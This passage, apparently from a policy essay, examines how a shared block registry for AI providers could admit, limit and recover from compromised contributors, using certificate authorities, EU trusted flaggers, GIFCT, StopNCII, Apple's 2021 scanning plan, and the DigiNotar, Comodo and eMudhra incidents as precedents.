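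Manifold read the code of all 23 plugins and found nothing malicious, so the case is evidence of a weak check rather than an attack. One of the plugins was `@openclaw/security-gate`. ClawHub's *Openclaw Security Gate* describes it as a safety checkpoint that helps OpenClaw decide whether to allow or block other plugins. ClawHub's scanner passed it on 31 March 2026, finding that the plugin "appears to be what it claims". That may well have been true of the code, but the scanner was checking what the plugin did, and the problem was who had published it. A registry that reviews only the content of its entries could miss squatting in the same way.

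### Why code is harder

A domain has one registered holder at a time, and anyone can use the DNS to test who controls it. Barnes and colleagues point out that few other kinds of identifier have a standard way to prove possession. Code has none. Copyright exists without registration, copies are identical to the original, and thousands of companies may have the right to use the same library, so a registry would have to infer ownership from weaker evidence.

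The closest equivalent to the domain test is proving control of a repository, the place where programmers keep a project and its history. The operator could issue a random token and ask Acme to add it to the repository, which would prove that Acme can change that repository today. But anyone can copy a public project into a new repository and control the copy, and a thief can do the same with stolen code. The test works reasonably well for a famous open-source project, because the operator can insist on its well-known address. For private code, the operator usually cannot tell which repository came first.

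Signed commits add some evidence of a project's history. A commit is a recorded change to a project, and a programmer can sign it with a private key. The signature proves that someone with the key approved that version of the code. It doesn't prove who wrote the code or when, because a thief can sign stolen code, and the programmer's own computer sets the commit's date and can set a false one. Several years of commits signed by dozens of known Acme employees would be much harder to fake convincingly, but small companies often have no such record.

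A timestamped commitment is better evidence of when Acme had the code. Acme computes a hash of its code together with a secret random value and has an independent service record the hash and the date. The hash reveals nothing useful about the code. If there is a dispute, Acme shows the operator the code and the random value, and the operator checks that they produce the recorded hash. Acme can also combine the hashes of many files in a tree, which lets it prove that one file was included without showing the rest.

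Suppose Acme makes a commitment to its code in January, and an intruder copies the code in March and registers patterns from it in April. Acme can prove that it had the code in January, and the intruder can't prove having it that early. But if Acme waits until May to make its commitment, the evidence favours the intruder. The method therefore protects companies that use it routinely and could hurt those that don't know about it. A commitment also shows only that someone had the code, not that they wrote it. Someone can download an open-source library and commit to it the same day, so the operator would still need to search public code for earlier copies.

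The operator could instead reserve prefixes. Once Acme has proved control of its domain, the registry could give it the exclusive right to register patterns that begin with `acme_internal_`. That would stop a squatter from registering them later, provided the registry checked its old entries, which ClawHub did not do. It would not protect the many parts of Acme's code that don't use the prefix. Two unrelated companies can also both be called Acme, and a company that reserved a prefix as general as `core_` would be claiming names that a lot of unrelated software uses.

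None of this evidence would show that Acme may block other people, such as customers who use its public API. For a block entry, the operator needs to know whether strangers could legitimately have the same text, and even perfect proof of authorship doesn't establish that.

The strongest option is probably a planted honeypot whose text is a long random string that the operator generates, because nobody else could have had an earlier claim to it. For older code with no planted strings, the operator could accept a verified domain as enough proof for patterns that affect only Acme's own accounts, and ask for an early commitment and a search of public code before a pattern affects anyone else.

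### Accounts and images

Ownership is often the wrong test for registering an account. Someone whose account has been hijacked could prove control by logging in and posting a token, if the hijacker hasn't changed the password. But a company that reports an account for fraud doesn't claim to own it and can't post a token from it, so the operator has to judge evidence of what the account did or decide how far to trust the company. Similarly, the IWF's authority to register hashes comes from its assessors having looked at the pictures.

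An ownership test can go badly wrong for intimate images. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs StopNCII for adults who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures without consent, or who know that someone already has. Like Take It Down, which covers pictures of people under 18, StopNCII receives only a hash of each picture. Participating companies look for matching pictures and decide whether each match breaks their own rules.

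To confirm that the user appears in the picture, StopNCII would need the picture itself and probably a photo ID. It would then hold the images its users most want to keep private, along with their names. Some victims would refuse, and others have no suitable ID or are afraid that a partner will find out.

The kinds of evidence that suit code would often favour the abuser here. An ex-partner who took the picture usually owns the copyright and may have the original file with the earliest date, while the victim may have only a copy that arrived with a threat.

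Even a check that stops most false entries could do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 people submit hashes and 20 of the submissions are false. A demand for proof stops 18 of the 20 but also puts off 30% of the 980 genuine victims, or 294 people. The registry would lose about 16 genuine entries for every false one it kept out, so the check would be worthwhile only if a false entry did more than 16 times as much harm as a missing genuine one. These numbers are invented, and the share of victims who would give up could be much lower or higher, but it would have to be very low for the check to do more good than harm.

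The harm from a false entry depends mostly on what happens after a match. Suppose somebody submits the hash of a politician's campaign photo. If matches are removed automatically, the false entry can be used to censor the photo, but a reviewer who checks the match first will see an ordinary photo and leave it up. So a registry can accept hashes from victims without proof if enforcers look at the matching picture before they do anything serious. An AI provider might pause an edit to a matching picture while someone checks it, but it shouldn't ban the account because of an unverified hash.

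## Admitting contributors and requiring them to agree

If no test can prove that an entry is right, a registry has to rely on the judgement of whoever made it, so the operator must decide whose judgement is good enough. Root programs rightly have a demanding procedure for this, because a certificate authority they admit can usually vouch for any website.

### How a certificate authority gets in

Suppose a company called Northgate wants Firefox to accept its certificates. Version 3.1 of Mozilla's root store policy sets out most of what it has to do:

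1. Northgate creates a root key, the private key from which all its certificates will draw their authority, while an auditor watches. The key can be at most five years old when Northgate applies.
2. It publishes a practice statement explaining how it checks applicants, issues certificates and cancels them.
3. It hires an independent auditor to examine its work against WebTrust, a set of criteria used by accountants, or against standards from the European body ETSI. The audits must cover the whole period since the key's creation, without gaps.
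4. It files all this in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programs share. CCADB also asks applicants to explain why anyone should consider them and what unique function they serve.
5. A six-week public discussion follows. Meanwhile, somebody reads the documents closely and looks for past problems. According to Mozilla's *CA/Application Verification*, this reviewer can come from Mozilla, another root program or the wider community.
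6. Each root program makes its own decision, on its own timetable.

The Chrome Root Program's *Apply for inclusion* describes a similar application process through the same database, so Northgate can reuse most of its paperwork, but it still has to convince each browser maker separately.

Mozilla can also reject an application based on the warning signs listed in its *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, such as an address that is only a mail drop, or an inexperienced audit team from a firm that has never audited a publicly trusted authority. Mozilla weighs these signs together and doesn't have to explain a refusal. This discretion is useful because a determined fraudster can satisfy a checklist, but it is hard on honest applicants, who can only appeal to a Firefox committee.

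Northgate's duties continue after it is admitted. Every year it must pass a new audit and assess its own compliance, and it must report its mistakes publicly. If it creates a subordinate certificate that can issue further certificates, it must disclose the certificate within seven days and before anyone uses it. It must also tell Mozilla before its ownership changes, and a sale that adds risk leads to a public discussion. Without these rules, someone who could never pass the admission process could buy a company that had. Even an authority that follows the rules must eventually apply again, because Mozilla stops trusting a root key for websites after 15 years.

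An audit is weaker evidence than it may sound because the authority hires the auditor, and the published result is mostly an opinion that the authority met the criteria. *MRSP 3.1* (Wilson, April 2026) proposed changes to Mozilla's policy, partly to address gaps between these opinions and the practices they are supposed to assess. For audit periods starting from July 2027, authorities must also obtain a report of which controls the auditor tested, how, and with what results. Mozilla can request this report, but the public can't.

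Another new rule would be easy for an AI registry to copy. From July 2027, authorities may not use words such as "promptly" or "periodically" in their practice statements where they could reasonably give a number. If a contributor promises to review disputed entries within 48 hours, rather than "promptly", anyone with a dated complaint can show if it breaks the promise.

### Trusted flaggers in the EU

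The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved organisations, called trusted flaggers, priority when they report illegal content to online platforms. Under Article 22, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a flagger must have expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. An organisation applies to the regulator in its own country for this status. The status is then valid across the whole EU, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

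Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026. They include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, financial supervisors and private anti-piracy firms. They submit about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026).

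Gaining admission takes a lot of work. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven flaggers, one of which had spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours on its application. Interviewees also described fitting the work around their other duties, without extra money. All seven organisations had been admitted, so the interviews can't show how many others gave up or never applied. But a long application probably deters a small charity more than a company that removes pirated films for profit. Brandstätter (2026), in *Private companies can become ‘trusted flaggers,’ EU digital law draft guidance says*, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines allow commercial applicants but tell regulators to examine them more closely.

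National standards also differ. Flaggers at a workshop held by Sekwenz and colleagues compared what their regulators had asked of them and found, for example, different requirements for legal expertise. Since one country's approval applies throughout the EU, the most lenient regulator could set the standard for all of it. A root program avoids this problem by making its own decision, but it repeats work that others have done.

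Each flagger must publish a report at least once a year with the number of notices it sent, broken down by platform, type of content and what the platform did. If a platform finds that a flagger has sent a "significant number" of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform must tell the regulator. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it must suspend the flagger during the investigation. If the flagger no longer meets the conditions, the regulator must revoke its status after giving it a chance to respond.

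Article 22 doesn't say how many bad notices are significant, and bad notices are hard to count. One interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had rejected notices about illegal content by replying that it didn't break their terms of service. Such a refusal is weak evidence of whether the notice was accurate. Another interviewee thought that the EU's database of platform decisions contained fewer than ten of its reports, although it had sent tens. A regulator would therefore need to read a sample of the notices rather than rely on the refusal rate. Ireland adds a routine check by awarding trusted flagger status for three years at a time, as Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups* reports.

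A contributor's other powers also matter when deciding whether to admit it. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek flagger status. Frontex would also be able to ask national authorities to order removals, so a platform might treat its notices as orders. The Commission's own draft guidelines recommend keeping flagger status separate from the power to issue removal orders, and Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the proposal withdrawn. An AI registry would have the same problem if a contributor were also an enforcer's regulator or largest customer.

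The EU can tolerate some weak flaggers because a notice concerns particular content on one platform, and the platform still decides whether to remove it. The same admission test would be too weak for a registry whose entries took effect automatically at every AI provider.

### Companies that share terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body whose members share hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. Its database held about 2.4 million hashes in 2025, according to GIFCT (2026). Member companies both add hashes and enforce the database by checking their own services against it.

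GIFCT's *Membership* lists six criteria. A company must:

- ban terrorism or violent extremism in a public policy
- be able to handle reports from users and appeals
- be willing to explore technical tools
- publish regular transparency reports
- commit publicly to human rights
- support civil society groups that work against extremism

GIFCT has more than 35 members, which also pay annual dues. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names Anthropic among seven companies that joined in 2025. Membership gives a company access to the database but, as with the IWF, doesn't prove the company uses it.

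These criteria are a reasonable test of whether a company runs its service responsibly, but they don't cover whether its staff can tell a terrorist video from a journalist's report about one. For that, GIFCT relies on checks when a hash is added and afterward. Each hash must fit a taxonomy, a set of rules about who produced the material and what it shows, and other members can say whether they agree with its labels and whether it belongs in the registry. GIFCT leaves each member to decide what to do about a match.

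GIFCT can also punish misuse. The penalties in its code of ethics (GIFCT, 2022) include temporary bans from particular tools, permanent bans, and loss of membership. GIFCT publishes only an anonymous summary of a temporary ban, so outsiders can't tell whose entries to treat with more care. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations by a GIFCT working group and START, a terrorism research consortium, for improving the database's accuracy and transparency, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

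### Why more contributors mean more risk

Even careful admission leaves each contributor with some chance of being hacked, bribed or badly run. Call that chance *p* per year, and suppose there are *n* contributors whose troubles are independent. One contributor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance that at least one is compromised is:

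1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the formula behind the earlier figure of 39% for 50 certificate authorities with a 1% chance each. Halving each authority's risk to 0.5% would lower the figure to about 22%, as would admitting only 25 authorities at 1% each.

The formula assumes that all contributors are equally risky, which is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 49 contributors each have a 0.2% chance of being compromised and one badly run company has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 27%, and turning away that company cuts it to about 9%. Admission checks are therefore most valuable if they can identify the few worst applicants, and much less valuable if they only add paperwork for the good ones. Such compromises do happen. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates.

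### Limiting what each contributor can cover

A scope limit restricts a contributor to certain names or subjects. It reduces what an intruder can do after a compromise, but it doesn't make a compromise less likely.

If only three of the same 50 authorities may issue certificates for a particular bank, the chance that at least one of the 50 is compromised this year is still 39%. But the chance that at least one of the three that can impersonate the bank is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If each contributor could cover only a fiftieth of all possible entries, with no overlap, the chance for any given victim would be 1%.

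On the web, a subordinate authority's certificate can include a list of permitted domains, called name constraints. If a university's authority may cover only `university.example`, a browser that enforces the constraint will reject any certificate it issues for a bank. Mozilla encourages such limits. A suitably constrained authority must appear in the CCADB but doesn't have to submit an audit report, which is sensible because a mistake by the university can harm only the university. Mozilla has also started to separate root certificates by purpose. Any root it has added since March 2025 can be trusted for either websites or email, and older roots trusted for both must be limited to one by the end of 2028.

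Flaggers have subject limits, and platforms have to give priority only to notices within those subjects. The European Commission's list gives the French branch of the animal charity IFAW one subject, animal welfare, while the French child protection group e-Enfance has eight, including scams and illegal products. Applicants have a reason to ask for more subjects than they need. Sekwenz and colleagues found that three of the seven organisations had declared more areas of expertise than their websites described. A registry could start each contributor with one narrow subject and widen it after a year of accurate entries.

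Limits on which subjects a contributor may cover are much harder to enforce on hashes than on domain names. A browser can read the name in a certificate and check it against a list of permitted names. A hash doesn't reveal what the picture shows, so somebody would have to look at the picture to enforce the limit. If an intruder took over a child protection group's account, they could submit the hash of a political cartoon, and the registry would label it as child abuse material like everything else from that group.

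### Requiring two contributors to agree

A threshold rule lets an entry take effect only when a set number of contributors endorse it. If the number is two, one compromised contributor can't do anything alone. The chance that at least two are compromised in the same year is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

The last term removes the cases in which exactly one is compromised. With a 1% chance for each contributor, the results are:

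| Contributors | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 90 | 60% | 23% |

For 50 contributors, the rule cuts the risk from 39% to about 9%. The actual risk should be even lower, because both compromised contributors must endorse the same false entry, and two unrelated attackers are unlikely to choose the same one.

Two things make the threshold less protective. First, the compromises don't have to happen at the same time. If an attacker uses one contributor's account in March and another's in October, the March endorsement may still be pending, unless the registry deletes old endorsements or somebody has noticed the first intrusion. Second, a fixed threshold gets weaker as the registry grows. With 90 contributors, the number of EU flaggers, the chance of two compromises is 23%, more than half the risk that a 50-member registry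 faces with no threshold.

Scope limits solve much of this second problem. If only three contributors can make entries on a subject, and two of them must agree, the chance that two or more are compromised in a year is about 0.03%. Each entry then needs agreement from two people who know the subject, rather than from any two of the 90 contributors.

### What agreement costs

A threshold rule also excludes true entries that only one contributor knows about. Suppose three hotlines work on the same subject and each independently finds 30% of the material. Out of 1,000 items, at least one hotline would know of about 657, but two or more would know of only 216, so a threshold of two would exclude about two thirds of the genuine entries. In practice, several hotlines are likely to have seen a picture that has circulated for years, so the rule would mostly exclude new and rare material. Losing new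 pictures is worse because they are more likely to show a child who is still in danger.

Requiring agreement about categories can have a similar drawback. When several technology companies set up the database that GIFCT now runs, they limited it to material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, because they could all accept that list. GIFCT (2021) explains that nearly all the hashes therefore concerned groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and that the manifestos of far-right attackers didn't qualify. GIFCT has since added recordings that attackers made of their own violence, and later their manifestos, but the companies took years to agree to these additions.

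Some registries can't use a threshold. Only Acme knows which strings it has planted in its private code, so no other company can honestly endorse them. With a threshold, Take It Down would lose nearly all its entries, since the teenager who submits a hash may be the only person willing to report the picture. These registries have to limit what an entry can do instead, for example by having a person review matches against unverified hashes.

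A registry can reduce the losses by basing the action on the number of endorsements. One endorsement could send a match to a human reviewer, and two could block it automatically. The operator could also ask a second contributor to check each new item, which would recover many of the lost entries but add some delay. Enforcers might not need the operator's help. If GIFCT's members can see each other's feedback, a cautious company could act automatically only on hashes that another member has confirmed.

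### When contributors copy one another

Two endorsements are much more reliable than one only if the second contributor checked the material itself. Suppose two hotlines each misjudge one picture in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge the same picture about once in a million. But if the second hotline saves time by accepting half of the first one's entries without looking, both will endorse about 500 false entries per million pictures, and the registry will record them all as confirmed.

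Contributors may be tempted to copy entries because it lengthens a list with little work and spares them from viewing the material. Copying is hard to detect from outside because an independent assessment and a copied one produce the same hash. The IWF avoids the problem by having its own assessors view every image, though this is slow. An operator could test for copying by including a few images it has already classified among those a contributor must judge. It could also record where each contributor got an item and count endorsements from the same source only once.

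Contributors can fail together even if they don't copy each other. Two hotlines might use the same faulty classifier, store their data with the same hacked supplier, or depend on the same government for money. The number of organisations is therefore a poor measure of their independence. Apple's best-known attempt at a threshold rule counted countries as well as organisations.

### Apple's 2021 plan

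In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the US would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes built into the operating system. The result would be hidden from both the phone and its owner. Apple could read the results only after an account reached about 30 matches. An Apple employee would then look at the matching pictures before the company closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

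Apple said it would add a hash to the list only if at least two child safety organisations operating under different governments had submitted it. It would discard a hash submitted only by American organisations, for example. The rule was meant to stop a government from using a child safety organisation to search for pictures of protests or dissidents.

More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They mainly feared that governments would press the company to search for other kinds of pictures once the scanning software was on every phone. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and ship the same list to every country, and that its reviewers would notice if the matches weren't child abuse images. It also offered a way for outside auditors to confirm that the list followed the two-jurisdiction rule, which raises the problem of how to audit entries that must stay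 secret.

These replies partly answer the objection. The rule would have made it much harder for a single government, or a single hacked organisation, to add a picture secretly. It would have offered less protection against two governments that wanted the same picture on the list, and none against a change to the rule itself. The security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that scanning on people's own devices would be open to this kind of expansion. Apple's promise to refuse was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but the company can't guarantee that no country where it sells phones will pass a law requiring such an expansion.

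Two organisations could also have satisfied the rule by submitting a hash that one had received from the other, since child safety organisations in different countries exchange hashes, for example through NCMEC's sharing platform. Requiring the organisations to be from separate countries made them politically more independent, but didn't by itself ensure that two people had looked at the picture.

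Even if both child safety organisations were right about an entry, an innocent picture could still match it. Within about two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of Apple's hashing software from existing devices and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't final, and that a second hash on its servers and the human review would catch such cases.

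Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody tried to get a false entry past the two-jurisdiction rule. When a child safety group pressed the company to reconsider in 2023, Apple replied that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Its critics had made a similar argument two years earlier.

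## When a contributor is compromised: DigiNotar, Comodo and eMudhra

The weakest-link formula gives the chance that at least one contributor is compromised in a year, but not how much harm follows. The harm depends on how soon somebody notices, whether anyone can list the false entries, and how quickly enforcers can stop acting on them. Past failures at certificate authorities include good and bad examples of all three.

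### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included much of the Dutch government. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its public web servers and from there reached the machines that signed certificates. DigiNotar had passed its regular audits, but the Dutch security firm Fox-IT later found that the signing machines all belonged to one Windows network, so one stolen administrator login gave access to all of them. Fox-IT also found that the password was weak.

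In July the intruder used the machines to issue false certificates for Google, Skype and many other names. Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. One covered every address ending in `google.com`, so anyone who held it and controlled part of the network between a user and Google could pose as Gmail and read the user's password and mail.

Somebody used the false Google certificate this way against people in Iran. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server logged these requests. Fox-IT found requests about the false certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

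DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when a routine check found certificates with no matching paperwork. It cancelled the false certificates it found but missed the Google one, and it did not tell the browser makers or the public. The news came out almost six weeks later, when an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a warning on Gmail. Chrome contained a list of the keys that Google's own sites could use, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Most of the interception in Iran took place in August, so telling the browser makers in July would probably have prevented most of it.

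The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, and investigators found serial numbers on its systems that matched no certificate they could identify. Nobody could produce a full list of the false certificates, so browser makers could not block them one by one and stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. Mozilla at first exempted the Dutch government's certificates at the government's request, but withdrew the exemption within days. DigiNotar's validity service had approved any certificate not on a list of cancelled ones, and the company changed it to reject any certificate it had no record of issuing. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. Google describes the case in the Chromium browser's blocklist as "a complete CA compromise".

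### Comodo, 2011

Three months before the DigiNotar break-in, an intruder obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger authority, without breaking into its signing machines. Comodo let resellers check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011 the intruder used the login of a reseller in southern Europe to submit requests and approve them. Comodo's systems then issued nine certificates for seven domain names, including those of login pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft.

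The intruder could have used these certificates for the same kind of spying as in Iran, but had much less time. Comodo noticed within hours, cancelled all nine and told the browser makers, who blocked them over the next eight days or so. Comodo found only one of the nine in use on a live website. Because its systems had recorded every certificate, browsers could block those nine and keep trusting Comodo's other certificates.

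No root program had vetted the reseller, yet it could decide who got a certificate that every browser would accept. Suppose an authority has a 1% chance of being compromised each year and lets 20 resellers approve requests, each with the same independent risk. The chance that at least one of the 21 is compromised in a given year is 1 − 0.99^21, or about 19%, and the root program would have vetted only the authority. The CA/Browser Forum now bans authorities from handing the domain check to outside companies, which closes this particular route.

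Authorities can also delegate the power to sign. In November 2011, Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in DigiCert Sdn. Bhd Intermediate Certificate Authority* reported that a Malaysian company operating under the authority Entrust had issued 22 certificates with weak keys. Mozilla saw no sign of fraud, but the weak keys had allowed attackers to compromise the certificates. An AI registry could have the same problem if it admitted a careful child protection hotline that then gave a contractor its upload password.

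### eMudhra: eight keys that anyone could work out

eMudhra was one of the few Indian authorities that the major browsers trusted. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, a scripted procedure for creating keys, for eight intermediate certificates, subordinate ones that let an authority serve customers while its root key stays locked away. Six of the eight were for websites and two were for signing software.

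eMudhra planned to move these keys to data centres in the US and Europe, because some customers needed their data kept there. According to company statements quoted by Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, the script first generated good keys inside a secure hardware device. Then, to rehearse the move, it encrypted each key, decrypted it and imported it again. The device now held two objects with the same label for each certificate. The staff didn't realise that the two contained different data, and eMudhra issued the certificates for the re-imported keys, which were extremely weak. When Hochstein wrote on 1 November 2026, it was still unclear how the rehearsal had produced them. eMudhra has hired KPMG to investigate.

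The weakness is simple to describe. In this type of cryptography, the private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on a curve:

*Q* = *d* × *G*

*G* is a fixed, public starting point, and multiplying it by *d* means adding together *d* copies of *G* under the curve's arithmetic. Computing the public key *Q* from the private key *d* is easy. Working backwards is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities. But each of eMudhra's eight private keys was below 256, so an attacker could find one by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second. The keys ranged from 4 to 237.

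Without breaking into eMudhra's systems, anyone who did this could issue a certificate for any website, and could use the two software keys to make malware look as if it came from a trusted publisher. DigiNotar's intruder had to use DigiNotar's machines, which left some traces there, but somebody with eMudhra's keys could forge certificates on their own computer and leave nothing in eMudhra's records. eMudhra's statement that none of the eight had issued certificates to customers therefore does not rule out forgeries.

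In May 2025 a second authority, Sectigo, widened the exposure by cross-signing all eight keys, issuing another certificate for each key under one of its own roots. Cross-signing helps a newer authority reach software that doesn't have its root. As a result, software that had never trusted eMudhra could still accept a forged certificate through Sectigo.

### Almost 18 months of missed chances

Within weeks, Sectigo noticed a problem with the signed lists eMudhra publishes of certificates it has cancelled. On 29 May 2025, eMudhra had published lists for the six website intermediates with signatures that didn't match the intermediates' certificates. The incident record, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), shows that Sectigo emailed a warning on 3 June and that eMudhra's mail filter quarantined it. A second email got through two days later. eMudhra published corrected lists the next morning, blamed a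 manual process that had used the wrong keys, and added an automatic check that each signature matches its certificate.

The same mix-up probably caused the faulty lists. eMudhra would have signed them with the good keys while the certificates contained the weak ones, though the record doesn't establish this. The corrected lists matched the certificates, so eMudhra must have signed them with the weak keys. The new check tested only whether the keys and certificates matched, so it would pass a private key of 4.

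Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that, by eMudhra's account, two independent audits also missed the flaw. A public key made from the number 4 is a valid point on the curve, and as Helme points out, the certificate passes every check of its structure. An auditor who reviewed the paperwork and the format could therefore find nothing wrong, because only trying small numbers would have exposed the problem.

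An outsider nearly found the eMudhra key much earlier, as Hanno (2026) describes in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*. In November 2025 a contributor to badkeys, a tool Hanno develops to scan for insecure public keys, suggested a check for small private keys. Hanno already had a script that generated keys from numbers up to 16, and regularly scanned the certificates that authorities disclose in the CCADB. If Hanno had added the script's output to the tool's blocklist, those scans would have found the private key, which was 4. But Hanno wanted a more general method and spent the following months on a different flaw.

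A researcher using the name Wayne found the keys with another tool and reported them on 17 October 2026. As proof, Wayne used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", according to the disclosure site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Anyone could check those signatures against the public certificates, so the browser makers didn't need to trust Wayne or wait for eMudhra to agree.

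### Blocking the keys

The browser makers moved quickly once they had the report:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | eMudhra creates the weak keys |
| May 2025 | Sectigo cross-signs them |
| 17 October 2026, 18:05 UTC | Google receives the report |
| 17 October, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox; Google blocks them in Chrome the same day |
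| 19 October | Apple blocks them |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla announces the incident |
| 22 October | eMudhra announces its exit |

Mozilla blocked the compromised certificates in just under three hours. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* describes the central blocklist it used, which Firefox picks up without an update or a restart. Google, which has a similar system, blocked hashes of the public keys rather than individual certificates, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). This covered the certificates from both eMudhra and Sectigo, since they shared the same keys.

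eMudhra's chairman said that the company cancelled the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery. That was reasonably fast, but Firefox users would have stayed exposed for about 11 hours longer if Mozilla had waited for it. Cancellation also helps only if the user's software checks for it.

The eight were unusually easy to block because they had few or no customers. eMudhra said that they had issued no certificates to websites, although someone, apparently an employee, wrote in the incident discussion that one of the eight had gone into production. Removing the root certificate above them was more disruptive. Mozilla removed it on 20 October from the list of authorities that it shares with other software, and Jackson warned that users of that software would lose access to some servers until those servers switched certificates.

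Much of that other software was less protected than the browsers. Helme names the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, and the code-sharing tool git. By default, most such software trusts a list of authorities stored on the computer and doesn't check whether an authority has cancelled a certificate. Many installers use these tools to fetch a program and run it immediately, so a forged certificate could let an attacker run code on the machine.

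Suppliers of several of these lists released new versions within days, but every copy has to be updated. The intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security company Sonatype, told Greig that forgotten software containers, embedded devices and products with their own lists would take longest to fix. An AI registry would have the same problem if enforcers downloaded the list and kept old copies.

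### What the empty logs could show

Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari accept a website certificate only if it comes with proof that a public transparency log has received it. The logs contained no website certificates issued from the eight intermediates, which is strong evidence that nobody successfully used a forged one against these browsers with their normal settings.

The empty logs are no evidence either way about attacks on software that doesn't ask for this proof. An attacker who forged a certificate to intercept downloads by curl would have kept it out of the logs, because submitting it would have alerted people without making the attack work any better. The logs are no help with the software-signing keys either, because the logs that browsers rely on are for website certificates.

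CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, had seen no malicious use by 21 October, according to *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because a forged certificate used once against one company's servers might leave no trace that anyone would recognise a year later.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare looked for attempted attacks after the announcement. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) summarises its figures. The roughly 22,000 connection attempts took place over one week, and in about 160 of them the name in the certificate didn't match the site the user's software had asked for. Some of these attempts may have been tests by researchers, and the count can't show whether anybody had quietly used the keys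 in 2025.

### eMudhra leaves the business

On 22 October, five days after Wayne's report, eMudhra announced that it would stop issuing website certificates. Its chairman blamed rising compliance costs, competition from authorities that issue free certificates, and attention on social media that was "out of proportion" to the size of the business. The certificates brought in about 1% of the company's revenue, but its shares fell 40% in the two days after the disclosure. A contributor like this earns little from making entries compared with the damage a bad entry can do to its reputation. Evidently nobody tested the keys, although that risk ought to encourage care.

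Google decided to restrict a second eMudhra root that Chrome still trusted, although nobody had shown that its key was weak. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly ruled out further risk when questioned about how it handled keys. Google therefore announced that Chrome would reject any certificate under this root that first entered a log after 16 November 2026, but would continue to accept those logged by then.

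The method doesn't rely on eMudhra to date certificates honestly. An authority can write any date on a certificate, but the log supplies its own timestamp. Google could stop new certificates without breaking sites that already had one. The method also put the burden of proof on eMudhra. That seems right for a contributor whose entries can affect every website, even though it means a company can lose its position without anyone proving a second fault.

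### Preparing a registry for the same thing

Some of these failures would be easy to prevent. If contributors sign their entries, the operator can test their keys for known weaknesses before accepting them. This would be particularly important for the signed markers that Raz and colleagues describe, because a key like eMudhra's would let a stranger create as many valid markers as they wanted.

The operator should also keep its own record of every submission, including the time and the account used, where no contributor can edit it. Comodo needed only a small repair because it could list its nine false certificates, while DigiNotar collapsed because it could not list all of its own. A separate record would show everything an intruder could have added through the contributor's account, although it would not show which entries are false.

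Each AI provider needs a way to stop acting on one contributor's entries within hours, without waiting for the contributor or the operator. It should test this in advance, because a provider that has merged all its lists into one file may be unable to tell which contributor supplied each entry. The registry also needs an address where outsiders can report problems, and someone to check its inbox and spam folder. In all three cases the contributor had an interest in playing down the problem, and although Comodo still reported it quickly, DigiNotar did not.

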